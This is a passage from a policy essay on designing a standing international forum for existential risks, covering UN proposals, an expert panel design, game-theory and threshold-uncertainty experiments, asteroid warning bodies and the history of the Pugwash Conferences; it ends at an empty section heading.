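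His second proposal, the Emergency Platform, was for a crisis already under way. A large enough shock would trigger it automatically, bringing together experts and the leaders of governments, UN agencies, international banks, companies and civil-society groups. He stressed that it would not be a permanent body, and he set out the idea in detail in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023).

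Governments took up the plan at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. Shortly before the summit, the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, reported in *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (2024) that critics had already influenced the drafting. It expected disputes to continue over who could trigger the platform and who would pay for it. The summit adopted a Pact for the Future, a Global Digital Compact and a Declaration on Future Generations, according to Digital Watch's *(Plenary segment & Closing) Summit of the Future*.

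The Pact reduced the platform to a commitment to "consider approaches" to complex global shocks. The text, which the United Nations' *Action 54(a)* reproduces, does not mention a platform or an automatic trigger. Any new approach must stay within existing authorities, involve consultation with member states and avoid duplicating the work of UN bodies that already respond to emergencies. By mid-2025 officials had formed an internal task team, written a short paper and planned to consult governments in the last quarter of the year.

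The third idea, repurposing the UN Trusteeship Council, was the closest to a standing forum. The Council, a principal UN organ, supervised territories on their way to self-government and suspended its work in 1994. Guterres invited states to reopen it as a multi-stakeholder body that would deliberate on behalf of future generations and advise on matters including "managing global public risks". It would have had a permanent legal existence and a staff, but no power to give orders.

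The plan does not appear to have been included in the Pact. It conflicted with the UN Charter, which reserves the Council's seats for states. Changing that would require an amendment ratified by two-thirds of the members, or 129 of 193, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A new body under the General Assembly would need only a resolution.

The results suggest that Guterres succeeded where he could act without new permission from governments. He could commission a survey and set up task teams himself, but when he asked for a standing power to convene leaders in a crisis, states agreed only to keep discussing it. A forum that meets on a fixed schedule would probably face less resistance than one that somebody can summon, although it would be poorly suited to a fast-moving emergency.

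### A panel that would report disagreement

*The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (IPGCR)* (Bressler and Alstott, 2023) presents the most detailed design, an expert body whose only job would be to review research on risks of human extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation. By that standard neither the Second World War, which killed about 3 per cent of humanity, nor the Black Death, which killed about 13 per cent, would qualify. The panel could discuss poverty or inequality only as a factor that makes a catastrophe more likely.

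The General Assembly would create the panel by resolution, as it endorsed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Each participating country would appoint one delegate to represent it politically and scientifically. The delegates would hold a large meeting every five years to choose leaders and approve a plan, with shorter meetings each year and remote votes in between. The rules would guarantee leadership positions for rich and developing countries, and for several academic disciplines.

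The authors sketch two working groups. One would assess particular dangers, such as nuclear weapons, AI, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The other would study questions that cut across them, including how to forecast rare events, how people misjudge risk and how to look out for dangers not yet known. A single report would go through the following steps:

1. The board of a working group proposes a topic. Delegates have a month to vote, and 90 per cent of those voting must approve.
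2. Two leaders, one from the natural or technical sciences and one from the social sciences if the topic is a particular danger, recruit volunteer authors. They spend about a year on a draft.
3. Outside experts review the draft over several months. The authors have to respond to their comments, which the panel publishes without names.
4. The authors revise the draft and add summaries and recommendations. Delegates have two months to comment, and vote on each recommendation so that the authors can see how much support it has.
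5. After final changes, delegates endorse the findings as a whole, the technical summary section by section and the summary for policymakers line by line. Each needs 90 per cent.

The paper says that scientific findings face a lower bar than policy recommendations, but both require the same percentage of votes. The difference is that delegates vote on the findings as a whole, while they can strike out individual recommendations. Slightly more than a tenth of the voting countries could therefore remove a recommendation they dislike.

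Bressler and Alstott want the panel's reports to set out where experts agree, where they disagree and how uncertain they are, rather than search for a consensus as the IPCC does. The reports would also include unlikely outcomes that most experts would leave aside. This is the panel's most attractive feature, and it makes sense for existential risk, where estimates differ so widely. But the scientists' freedom to report disagreement would not extend to the summary, the part ministers are most likely to read, because governments would still need near-agreement on every line.

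One of the authors accepted much of this when discussing the plan. In his view, the IPCC tends to be more cautious than the United States' national climate assessment because 195 governments have to approve what it publishes, and the new panel might be similarly cautious. He thought the panel's reports would still be useful because they would show which policies most of the world could tolerate.

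The process is also slow for AI, though the delay would matter much less for supervolcanoes. If expert review takes four months, the steps with a stated length add up to 19 months before the final changes. The UN's scientific panel says the length of task an AI system can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow about 7 to 27 times during the work on a single report.

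The plan's strong point is its low cost. Experts would write the reports without pay, and each working group would need only five to ten full-time staff. The plan compares this with the IPCC, whose annual budget was roughly $4.5 million. However, when the plan appeared, its author knew of nobody working to implement it.

The idea of a panel confined to AI got further. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) described four possible institutions. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would help experts reach a consensus on the potential benefits and dangers of the most advanced systems. The other three would set standards, widen access to the technology and carry out safety research. The UN has since created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose job is very like the one proposed for the Commission, though the paper did not necessarily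 lead to it.

### Would a panel polarise the subject?

A critic of the global panel argued that modelling it on the IPCC could turn existential risk into the same kind of political fight as climate change. The IPCC did most of its successful work when governments were keen to cooperate and willing to listen to scientists. Even then, the critic said, it did not meaningfully change climate policy. A new panel would start amid rivalry between great powers and popular resentment of international bodies. If a panel of global experts demanded difficult measures, such as limits on AI, politicians could campaign against the experts. He preferred to let individual countries take the lead.

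The panel's proposer replied that the IPCC had been a target of polarisation, not a cause, and that opponents of climate action would have fought just as hard without it. In his experience it had made the basic science harder to deny, and sceptics often made a point of saying they accepted its main findings. He added that national reports could exist alongside international ones, as they do for climate. He also pointed to a similar panel on biodiversity, founded in 2012, which to his knowledge nobody had credibly accused of dividing people.

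The critic thought biodiversity was an unfair comparison because hardly anyone in the United States treats it as a national political issue. He seems right. A panel on a subject few voters care about cannot show what would happen to one that recommended limits on a major industry. He also clarified that his concern was what a body like the IPCC represents to people who already distrust international authority, not anything the IPCC had done.

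Neither of them offered data, and the history of one panel cannot show what would have happened without it. The objection is more about presentation than about panels themselves. It applies equally to a UN office with "existential" in its name, and somewhat less to a meeting where governments of different political colours present their own assessments. A forum could reduce the danger by having countries report first and experts comment afterwards, though this would depend on governments having something honest to report.

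### Former leaders and an emergency session

Outside the UN, the InterAction Council, an association of former heads of government, has set up a Global Existential Security Threats Board, or EXIST Board, which first met in Beijing on 9 October 2024. The InterAction Council's *Strengthening Global Governance to Prevent Threats & Reduce Risks to Human Existence* (2025) lists the Club of Rome, the Club of Madrid and One Young World, an organisation for young leaders, among the founding members. The idea of involving young people goes back to a meeting in Belfast a year earlier, when eight young people met the former Irish prime minister Bertie Ahern and the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. They formed a Global Youth Security Council, which called for a specialised UN agency on existential threats in 2024, three years after the letter proposing an Office of Strategic Threats.

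Under its terms of reference, the board has two co-chairs, one from the youth council and one from among the former leaders. It aims to strengthen the world's ability to prevent existential threats. Its tasks include proposing legal and financial mechanisms and running a media campaign. The board's strategy names runaway climate change, synthetic pandemics, nuclear catastrophe and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

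The agenda around that core is very wide. The background material also mentions inequality, crowded cities and mass migration. At the second meeting, a video call in February 2025, participants discussed trade wars, misinformation and the weakening of democracy, according to the InterAction Council's *Second Meeting of the Global Existential Security Threats Board*. All of these could make a catastrophe more likely, but a board that meets for a few hours cannot do much about so many of them.

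The InterAction Council listed the board's secretariat, resources and relations with the UN and its member states as things "to be strengthened". Those are most of what separates a standing forum from a series of conversations between prominent people. The board's strategy also takes sides by calling on nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Officials from a state whose defence relies on the option of first use may be reluctant to treat the board as neutral.

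In March 2026 a different alliance, made up of more than thirty people from think tanks, universities and civil society, called for governments to meet at once in a special session of the General Assembly devoted entirely to AGI. The Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026) quotes Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, who said that the UN's new scientific panel would need a year to produce its first findings. He argued that AI would have advanced by several generations by then.

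The signatories wrote to the President of the General Assembly, the Secretary-General and the co-chairs of the scientific panel. None of them can call a special session alone, because the Charter requires a request from the Security Council or from a majority of member states, which is 97 governments. The Global Dialogue met four months later, but the General Assembly had created it the year before, so it was not a response to the letter.

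Glenn had also promoted the 2021 letter. At the time, he wanted one office to cover ten threats, so that immediate crises would not crowd out long-term ones. By 2026 he was asking for an urgent meeting about just one of the ten, AI. The change is understandable given how fast AI has moved, but it shows the pressure a broad forum would face from its own supporters to focus on a single urgent threat.

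### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Risks covered | Members | Task | Legal home | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Office of Existential Risk Reduction (2017) | All existential risks | UN staff | Coordinate agencies, support research, raise the alarm | Team in an existing UN body, later separate | Advice and warnings | Not created |
| UN Office of Strategic Threats (2021) | Ten listed threats to human survival | UN staff | Coordinate research | UN Secretariat | Research plans and forecasts | Not created |
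| Global Risk Report (2021) | 28 global risks, most of them not existential | None; the UN surveys outsiders | Inform member states | UN Secretariat | A report | Two editions |
| Emergency Platform (2021) | Any large global shock | Governments, UN, banks, companies, civil society | Coordinate the response to a crisis | UN protocols, no permanent body | Joint action | States agreed to "consider approaches" |
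| Reformed Trusteeship Council (2021) | Global risks, among other long-term matters | Multi-stakeholder | Deliberate for future generations | UN Charter | Advice | Apparently dropped |
| Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks (2023) | Extinction and global collapse | One delegate per country, volunteer experts | Review research | Under the General Assembly | Reports with recommendations | Not created |
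| Commission on Frontier AI (2023) | Advanced AI | Experts, with government backing | Build expert consensus | Intergovernmental body | Assessments | UN created a similar panel |
| EXIST Board (2024) | Very broad, with four priorities | Former leaders, youth and civil-society groups | Advocacy, strategy and contacts | None; private initiative | Strategy and campaigns | Met in October 2024 and February 2025 |
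| Special session on AGI (2026) | AGI | UN member states | Discuss how to govern AGI | General Assembly | Probably a declaration | Requested in March 2026 |

Fewer groups are behind these proposals than the number of rows suggests. The Club of Rome helped to found the EXIST Board and signed the letter on AGI, the Millennium Project had a part in both open letters, and three rows come from a single report by Guterres. A government gauging support for a forum should count organisations rather than proposals.

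### Which of them are forums

Only the reformed Trusteeship Council would have been a standing forum in the strict sense. The EXIST Board meets some of the conditions, since its participants talk and cannot make rules. But in early 2025 it had no proper secretariat yet and no mandate from governments.

The two UN offices would employ officials who might organise meetings, but the offices would not themselves be forums. The Emergency Platform would convene people only after a disaster had begun, which may be too late for an existential risk. On public attention, the Global Priorities Project made the related point that governments often act only after a shared trauma, which for an existential risk might be the catastrophe itself. A special session would in effect be a one-off summit.

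Bressler and Alstott designed an assessment panel, as did Ho's group. Bressler and Alstott's design already has some elements of a forum, because delegates from every participating country would meet each year, with a staff and a lasting mandate. The delegates would spend that meeting supervising the panel and voting on texts. Adding two days for governments to say what they had done about the previous year's reports, with companies and scientists present to question them, would bring the annual meeting close to a standing forum at little additional cost. The 90 per cent rule need not apply on those days, since discussion does not require endorsement.

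## Deciding what the forum is for and which risks it covers

A meeting can change what governments know about a danger and what they expect of each other, but it cannot by itself change what they stand to gain or lose. Before choosing which risks to cover, founders need to ask why governments are not already dealing with each one, because discussion does little to remove some obstacles.

### Two states and a shared catastrophe

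In a hypothetical case, two states could each give up a dangerous activity. A state would lose 10 by giving it up, and each would lose 100 if the catastrophe happened.

Suppose the catastrophe will happen unless both states hold back. A state that holds back gives up 10 whatever the other does, but it avoids a loss of 100 only if the other holds back too. If it puts the chance of that at *p*, holding back saves it 100*p* on average, so holding back is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. This is an assurance problem, in which each party will act if it trusts the others to act too.

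Suppose instead that each state's restraint cuts the chance of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, whatever the other does. A state that shows restraint gives up 10 and gains 8, and the other state gains 8 without giving up anything. Each would be better off by 6 if both showed restraint, but each state's own restraint leaves it worse off by 2. This is the free-rider problem, which also leads states to spend too little on safety.

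| Gain or loss to a state, compared with neither restraining | Assurance problem | Free-rider problem |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | +90 | +6 |
| Only this state restrains | −10 | −2 |
| Only the other state restrains | 0 | +8 |

A forum can solve the assurance problem. If a state arrives thinking that another state is 5 per cent likely to show restraint and leaves thinking 30 per cent, it has a reason to show restraint too. The same reassurance does not help with the free-rider problem, because a state does better by not restraining itself, however confident it is that the other will.

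Even an assurance problem becomes harder when states disagree about the danger. If a state thinks that a breach of restraint has only a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, its expected loss is 20 rather than 100, and it must be more than 50 per cent confident that the other state will comply before restraint is the better choice. If it puts the chance at 10 per cent or less, restraint is not the better choice even if the other state is certain to comply. Adding states also makes the problem harder. If the expected loss is 100 but ten states must all restrain themselves, each must think the other nine are each at least 77 per cent likely to comply, assuming they decide independently.

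A state racing a rival to build a weapon or an AI system has a motive to promise restraint falsely, because a rival that believes the promise will fall behind. The simple assurance problem lacks this motive, because a state that intends to carry on doesn't benefit from the other's restraint.

Preventing mirror bacteria looks much like an assurance problem. One laboratory could undo everyone else's restraint, but hardly anyone has a strong reason to do so. Limits on the most advanced AI are harder because a developer that slows down may lower the danger a little for everyone but lose customers to competitors, or let a rival state gain a military lead.

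Repetition can ease the free-rider problem. If the two states face the same choice every year, and each permanently stops restraining itself once the other cheats, a state that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 6 in every later year. A state would then keep its word as long as it valued each year at least a quarter as much as the year before. This supports having a recurring forum that records what its members have done, but only if members can see who has cheated.

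States have often managed to hide weapons and nuclear programmes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the treaty that banned them. The treaty has no inspectors, and defectors eventually exposed the programme. Iran hid nuclear work from an agency that does have inspectors, until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. The inspectors could then confirm the violation, whereas a forum without inspectors would have had only the accusation.

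### Experiments with known and unknown thresholds

Economists have studied the difference between the two problems by giving students small sums of money. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost about €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, knowing that neither was binding.

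Half of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips, and 18 of those 20 reached the target. In ten of the 20, the students knew only that they would lose between €10 and €20 if they failed, and all ten succeeded. The two groups that failed did so because one student in each bought far fewer chips than pledged.

In the other 20 groups, students bought their chips before a spinning wheel picked the required number, which could be anywhere from 100 to 200. These groups bought about half as many chips as the rest. Sixteen had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the remaining four had at best a one in five chance and also lost. Yet these 20 groups had proposed a higher target, averaging about 167 chips compared with about 150 in the rest.

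In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) repeated the game with narrower ranges and showed how little uncertainty it takes to cause this. The first and last rows below appear to reuse groups from the 2012 experiment.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
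| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Self-interest explains where cooperation broke down. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95, after the €0.05 the buyer gets back. If the target could lie anywhere in a range ten chips wide, one more chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is twenty chips wide, the extra chip is worth only €0.75, and the buyer is in the position of the state that pays 10 to get back 8. The chip is worth more than it costs only when the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips. So the same danger can be an assurance problem or a free-rider problem, depending on how precisely people know where it begins.

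This is a problem for most existential risks. Nobody knows how many cities would have to burn to cause a nuclear winter, or how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did no damage in the experiment, so a forum that spent its time refining estimates of the death toll might change little. Estimates of where the danger starts would be more useful, if scientists could make them precise enough.

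In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether a late warning could still get people to cooperate. They put 240 people into 40 groups of six and gave each player $40. Over ten rounds, players could pay into a common account and see what everyone else had paid. If the total fell short of a target, each player lost 90 per cent of the money they had left.

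| What the players knew about the target | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 9 of 10 |
| $0–240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $84–156 from round six | 4 of 10 |
| $0–240, then $108–132 from round six | 7 of 10 |

The narrow warning seems to have helped. Players who received it paid in significantly more during the second half than players who received no warning. With so few groups, though, the difference between seven groups and three could be due to chance. Only two of those ten groups reached $132, which would have made them completely safe at $22 per player.

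The groups that received no warning did better than the table suggests. They paid $101 on average, when about $107 would have been best for the group as a whole and a self-interested group would have been expected to pay about $11. Buying complete safety would have taken everything they had. Payments fell as the game went on, but perhaps players kept paying because each could see what the others had done. Hurlstone and colleagues did not test this by running groups without that information.

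The students were playing for pocket money and, unlike governments, were all equally rich, had no voters or armies, and could not punish one another. Still, the results should make a founder wary of pledges. When the target was vague, most students in the 2012 experiment promised more than they delivered. Another experiment, *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, found that communication helped cooperative players keep going but did not change how genuine free riders behaved.

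Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that negotiators should change the incentives instead of relying on fear. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In the free-rider example, a state that restrains could also impose a trade penalty of 3 on one that does not. A state that expects the penalty would then lose 2 by restraining and 3 by refusing. Restraining is the better choice if the state thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to restrain, so the free-rider problem becomes an assurance problem. A forum could design such a penalty and test whether governments would accept it, but treaty negotiators would have to adopt it.

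### How experts and treaties change conduct

Governments sometimes change their view of what is in their interest. In the early 1990s, the American political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. He argued that officials turn to such networks when they face unfamiliar technical questions, and that the experts can then influence what governments want.

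Anti-ballistic missiles, for example, can fuel an arms race, because each side may build more missiles to get through the other's defences. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) credits a community of natural and social scientists with persuading American officials of this danger during the 1950s and 1960s. Its members agreed on concrete policy goals and kept in contact with policymakers and Soviet scientists. The American and Soviet governments signed a treaty limiting anti-missile systems in 1972. The United States withdrew in 2002, so the experts' success in persuading earlier officials did not bind later ones.

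Experts who quarrel in public can lose this influence. Stix and Maas contrast the missile case with nanotechnology, where a 2003 dispute between the researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley turned into a caricature of the whole field. A forum can avoid this without hiding disagreement. Stix and Maas suggest borrowing an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two scientists may both support screening DNA orders, one because she fears extinction and the other because he fears a local outbreak.

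The forum's founders could name nuclear war as a subject in the charter without first agreeing on whether survivors would recover. Members could then hold their own views on whether nuclear war is an existential risk.

Treaties carry more legal weight than anything a forum produces, but even they have often failed to achieve their aims, except in trade and finance. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises this finding by Hoffman and co-authors (2022), who also identified enforcement as the main feature that drafters could change to make treaties more effective. Trade agreements probably do better because a country that breaks one can quickly lose something it values.

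Hoffman and co-authors also suggest that successful treaties work through socialisation and norms, not legal machinery alone. Officials come to regard certain conduct as normal, and a forum's regular meetings might contribute to that. But voluntary standards can also leave conduct unchanged. For *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment of health personnel*, researchers asked informants in four rich countries about the voluntary code. Both eleven months and four years after its adoption, most reported that it had led to no significant change in policy or regulation.

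These are reasons to give the charter a narrower purpose than "reducing existential risk". A purpose such as "Members will show each other what limits they have placed on mirror-life research" is something a meeting can achieve and an outsider can check. If the obstacle is that nobody wants to pay, the charter should direct the forum to draft a proposal on costs or penalties and submit it to a body with the power to adopt it.

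### One forum for all risks

Governments mostly deal with catastrophic dangers one at a time. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) lists the lack of policies that cover several risks together as one of the gaps in the present system.

A single forum could compare risks and ask whether governments are neglecting some of them. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century and note that no global fund is dedicated to preparing for extreme eruptions. Sundaram and Mani contrast the one in six with Ord's figure of one in 10,000, citing critics who think low estimates like his cause governments to neglect volcanoes.

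The two figures measure different things, however. Ord estimated the chance that an eruption would cause an existential catastrophe. Tambora's 1815 eruption was about magnitude 7, and civilisation survived it. Volcanic risk may still deserve more money, but a forum would have to put such estimates on a common basis before it could rank risks. Few governments have anyone whose job is to do that.

Some risks could also cause catastrophe in the same way. A large asteroid impact, a huge volcanic eruption or the smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Stauffer and colleagues cite estimates that a large eruption could disrupt the food supply of 1 to 2.9 billion people, and that up to 5 billion might starve in a nuclear winter. A plan for feeding people through several failed harvests would be useful in all three cases, but an arms-control body has little reason to write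 one.

In other cases, one technology makes another more dangerous. AI might help somebody design a pathogen, or give faulty advice to commanders in a nuclear crisis. The people who test AI models and the people who regulate dangerous pathogens work in different institutions, so a forum devoted to only one of these subjects might leave out experts it needs.

The third advantage of a broad remit is that it leaves room for dangers that no one has listed yet. Stauffer and colleagues began with 302 hazards that the UN's disaster-reduction office and the International Science Council had catalogued, and used 254 survey responses to find those that could escalate into a global catastrophe. Neither AI nor climate change was among the 302, so respondents had to add them.

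They propose organising governance around traits that the worst hazards share, such as rapid growth and effects on many systems at once. These traits are too general to keep an agenda short. The survey's ten leading hazards included harmful algal blooms and insecure internet-connected devices, alongside nuclear winter and deadly pandemics. A forum that covered everything on that list would soon resemble the existing broad risk reports.

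### One forum for each technology

A narrow forum is more likely to attract people with the authority to make decisions. A defence ministry decides how many missiles to keep on alert, while a health or agriculture ministry may license the laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Companies make many of the decisions about advanced AI. A government invited to a meeting on all three subjects will probably send a diplomat who can discuss them but has no authority to decide on any of them.

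A fair distribution of seats also depends on which risks the forum covers. According to Wasil and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency reserves 13 of the 35 places on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and elects the rest taking region into account. A broad forum could not copy this rule, because the countries that lead in nuclear technology are not always those that lead in AI or biotechnology. It would have to reserve seats for the leading countries in several fields, or not reserve seats for leading countries at all.

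Separate forums may also keep a dispute from spreading, though not reliably. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Both countries said they would keep to the treaty's limits. If one forum had covered nuclear weapons, AI and pathogens, Russia could have left all three discussions at once.

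The asteroid bodies show how well a narrow arrangement can work. National agencies had been rehearsing their response to an imagined impact, and the exercises showed that countries needed to coordinate better. In 2013 the UN's Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space recommended two new groups, as Sundaram and Mani recount. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which has more than 70 signatories, brings together the organisations that find and track asteroids. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group brings together countries with space agencies to work out how to deflect an asteroid. The UN's office for outer space affairs provides the group's secretariat.

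Both groups agreed in advance when to act, so nobody has to argue during an alarm about whether the danger is serious enough to discuss. The warning network issues a notice when an object more than about 10 metres wide has over a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. The planning group starts to consider missions when an object is wider than about 50 metres and has over a 1 per cent chance of impact within 50 years.

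Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. It was probably about 60 metres wide, enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten humanity. By late January 2025 its chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032 had passed 1 per cent. The network issued its notice, shared information with governments and organised more observations. The planning group discussed the asteroid too, but decided to wait for better data before recommending any mission.

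The estimated chance of impact then rose to about 3 per cent in mid-February, which frightened some people, before falling almost to zero within days. Such a rise is normal. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere along a line that is 100 Earth-widths long and includes the Earth. The chance of impact is about 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance is zero. According to Sundaram and Mani, observations had ruled out the danger by April 2025.

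The episode was a good test of the warning system but hardly tested the response. A NASA spacecraft had shown in 2022 that hitting an asteroid could change its orbit, but no government had to pay for a mission to 2024 YR4, choose between methods or accept the risk of failure. A real deflection could bring back some of the conflicts that the warning stage avoided. If it only partly succeeded, it might move the impact point from one country to another, and lawyers already have to consider which devices international law allows in space.

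### Why the asteroid model transfers badly

Nobody builds asteroids or profits from them. An astronomer in one country has no reason to hide an orbit from a colleague in another, and anyone with a good telescope can check the result. Closer monitoring by governments also does not make an asteroid move faster or become harder to detect.

Companies and states that create a danger may withhold information about it. An AI company may keep a worrying test result to itself because publishing it would help competitors or alarm investors. A government may classify research on pathogens. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the biological weapons treaty partly because it might expose companies' proprietary information.

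The 1 per cent trigger is difficult to copy as well. Astronomers calculate the odds from measured positions and well-tested physics, and they can correct them within days. Experts give widely different estimates of the risk from AI because they disagree about how the technology works and what people will do with it. A forum could use an observable event as a trigger, such as a test in which an AI model gives substantial help with a dangerous pathogen. But a company that knew the rule could avoid running the test.

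Only one capable and willing state is needed to deflect an asteroid, since a single successful mission protects everyone. With engineered pathogens, one careless laboratory can harm everyone, however careful the rest are. An asteroid forum can therefore succeed without Russia or China if another space power acts, but a forum on human-made dangers must include the states and companies most able to cause them.

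Natural pandemics fall somewhere in between. No government wants one, but if a government reports an outbreak, other countries may close their borders to its citizens. Under the International Health Regulations, WHO can declare an emergency and issue non-binding recommendations. An agreed system for declaring emergencies is much less useful when responding to a declaration is expensive. Sundaram and Mani cite a review of COVID-19 which found that many countries applied the regulations only in part, were not sufficiently aware of them or deliberately ignored them.

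Some of the asteroid bodies' practices would still be worth adopting. These bodies rehearse with imaginary cases and separate the people who estimate a danger from those who plan the response. A forum could rehearse a fictional pathogen leak, which would show officials whom to call without requiring any country to admit a real accident.

### A remit for a new forum

Anyone proposing a new forum for AI or biological weapons alone would have to show what it could do that the Global Dialogue or the treaty conferences could not. The clearest gap is between the existing bodies, so the case is stronger for a broad forum with a short agenda than for one that tries to supervise every technology.

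The forum's charter might give it three standing subjects: famine after a loss of sunlight, the use of AI to make pathogens, and serious new dangers that no other body has taken up. The forum would address nuclear war through its effects on the food supply. Governments that disagree completely about deterrence could still compare grain reserves, but they would have to pursue nuclear disarmament elsewhere.

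Each subject would need its own officials and experts, with a short joint session for the groups to compare what they had learned. The third subject would also need a rule for handing dangers over to other bodies. When a scientist reported something like mirror life, the secretariat could host the discussion for two years and then ask WHO, a treaty conference or another body to take charge. If none agreed, members would have to vote to keep it on the agenda and say which existing work they would drop.

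## Learning from scientists' private meetings

Scientists have been meeting in private to discuss dangerous technologies since the 1950s, and a few of these meetings may have changed what governments did. Privacy helped people speak frankly across political divides, but it also meant that records were sparse, so historians still disagree about how much the meetings achieved.

### How the Pugwash Conferences worked

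The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) called on scientists to "assemble in conference" and appraise the danger. Nine scientists signed it with Russell and Einstein. In July 1957, 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. Conferences followed once or twice a year, and they continue today.

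*The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) describes meetings that looked informal but were tightly controlled by a few people. A committee, which initially had five members, chose the place, the programme and the guests. It relied heavily on personal recommendations, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least once.

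A conference usually lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers in advance and argued about them in plenary sessions, and from 1961 smaller working groups discussed particular problems. The committee insisted on what is now often called the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but not reveal who said it. It also set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations and filled the spare hours with banquets, concerts and walks. According to the news site Scientific Russia, journalists waited outside until the end, when participants told them which issues had come up.

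Participants attended in a private capacity. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation until 1973, said they were "representing nobody but ourselves". They then passed ideas quietly to their governments through whatever contacts they had.

Those contacts were very uneven. The leading Soviet members belonged to their country's political elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Rotblat in Britain and the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch in the United States were outsiders who depended on better-connected colleagues. After a conference in Moscow in 1960, Western governments became more interested, and people close to them, such as Henry Kissinger and Solly Zuckerman, began to attend.

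### How independent the participants were

The scientists who attended Pugwash in a private capacity were only partly independent of their governments. Communist governments chose politically reliable scientists, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. American scientists were freer, but Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, note that some kept in close touch with the White House. In the early 1960s the State Department also forbade members of a government advisory board on arms control to pursue bilateral contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

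The meetings were useful despite government control, because a Soviet physicist whom the Kremlin trusted could carry an American argument to Soviet decision-makers, which a dissident could not have done. A forum that admitted only independent experts would lose this way of reaching the leaders of authoritarian states. It would do better to admit officials' trusted advisers and ask all participants to declare their employer and who paid for their travel.

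Closeness to power narrowed the discussion. In the 1960s the American and Soviet delegates took nuclear deterrence as their starting point, while Japanese scientists wanted to abolish the weapons. The committee also came to regard some famous supporters as troublesome, including Russell, whose manifesto had led to the meetings. Few women took part in the first two decades.

Critics in the West called Pugwash a communist front, and Soviet hawks said it served Western imperialism. Eaton made the Western critics harder to answer by befriending the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepting the Lenin Peace Prize. The scientists eventually gave up his money and struggled to replace it. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that the American group wanted $50,000 for 1963, worth about $410,000 in 2019, and in most years had to manage on roughly half that. A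 forum with several funders can turn one down without risking insolvency.

### What Pugwash did for the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground. British Pugwash says in *Pugwash history* that the organisation contributed to the treaty. Karnofsky adds that people closely involved in the negotiations credited the conferences directly, though he is summarising another writer's review of the literature.

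The best-known Pugwash proposal on a test ban was for monitoring underground tests. Western governments feared that the Soviet Union would pass off small explosions as earthquakes, and Soviet leaders regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At the London conference of September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed, automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes", which would reduce the need for inspectors. Khrushchev offered to accept a few that December. The two governments still could not agree on the number of inspections, so the test ban treaty left out underground tests and did not need the black boxes.

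Pugwash may still have helped by showing each side that the other was serious, but it was not the only channel. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until August 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had just frightened both leaders, and voters were worried about radioactive fallout. Because all of this favored a treaty, nobody can say how much later, if at all, it would have come without the scientists.

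### What Pugwash did for the 1972 missile treaty

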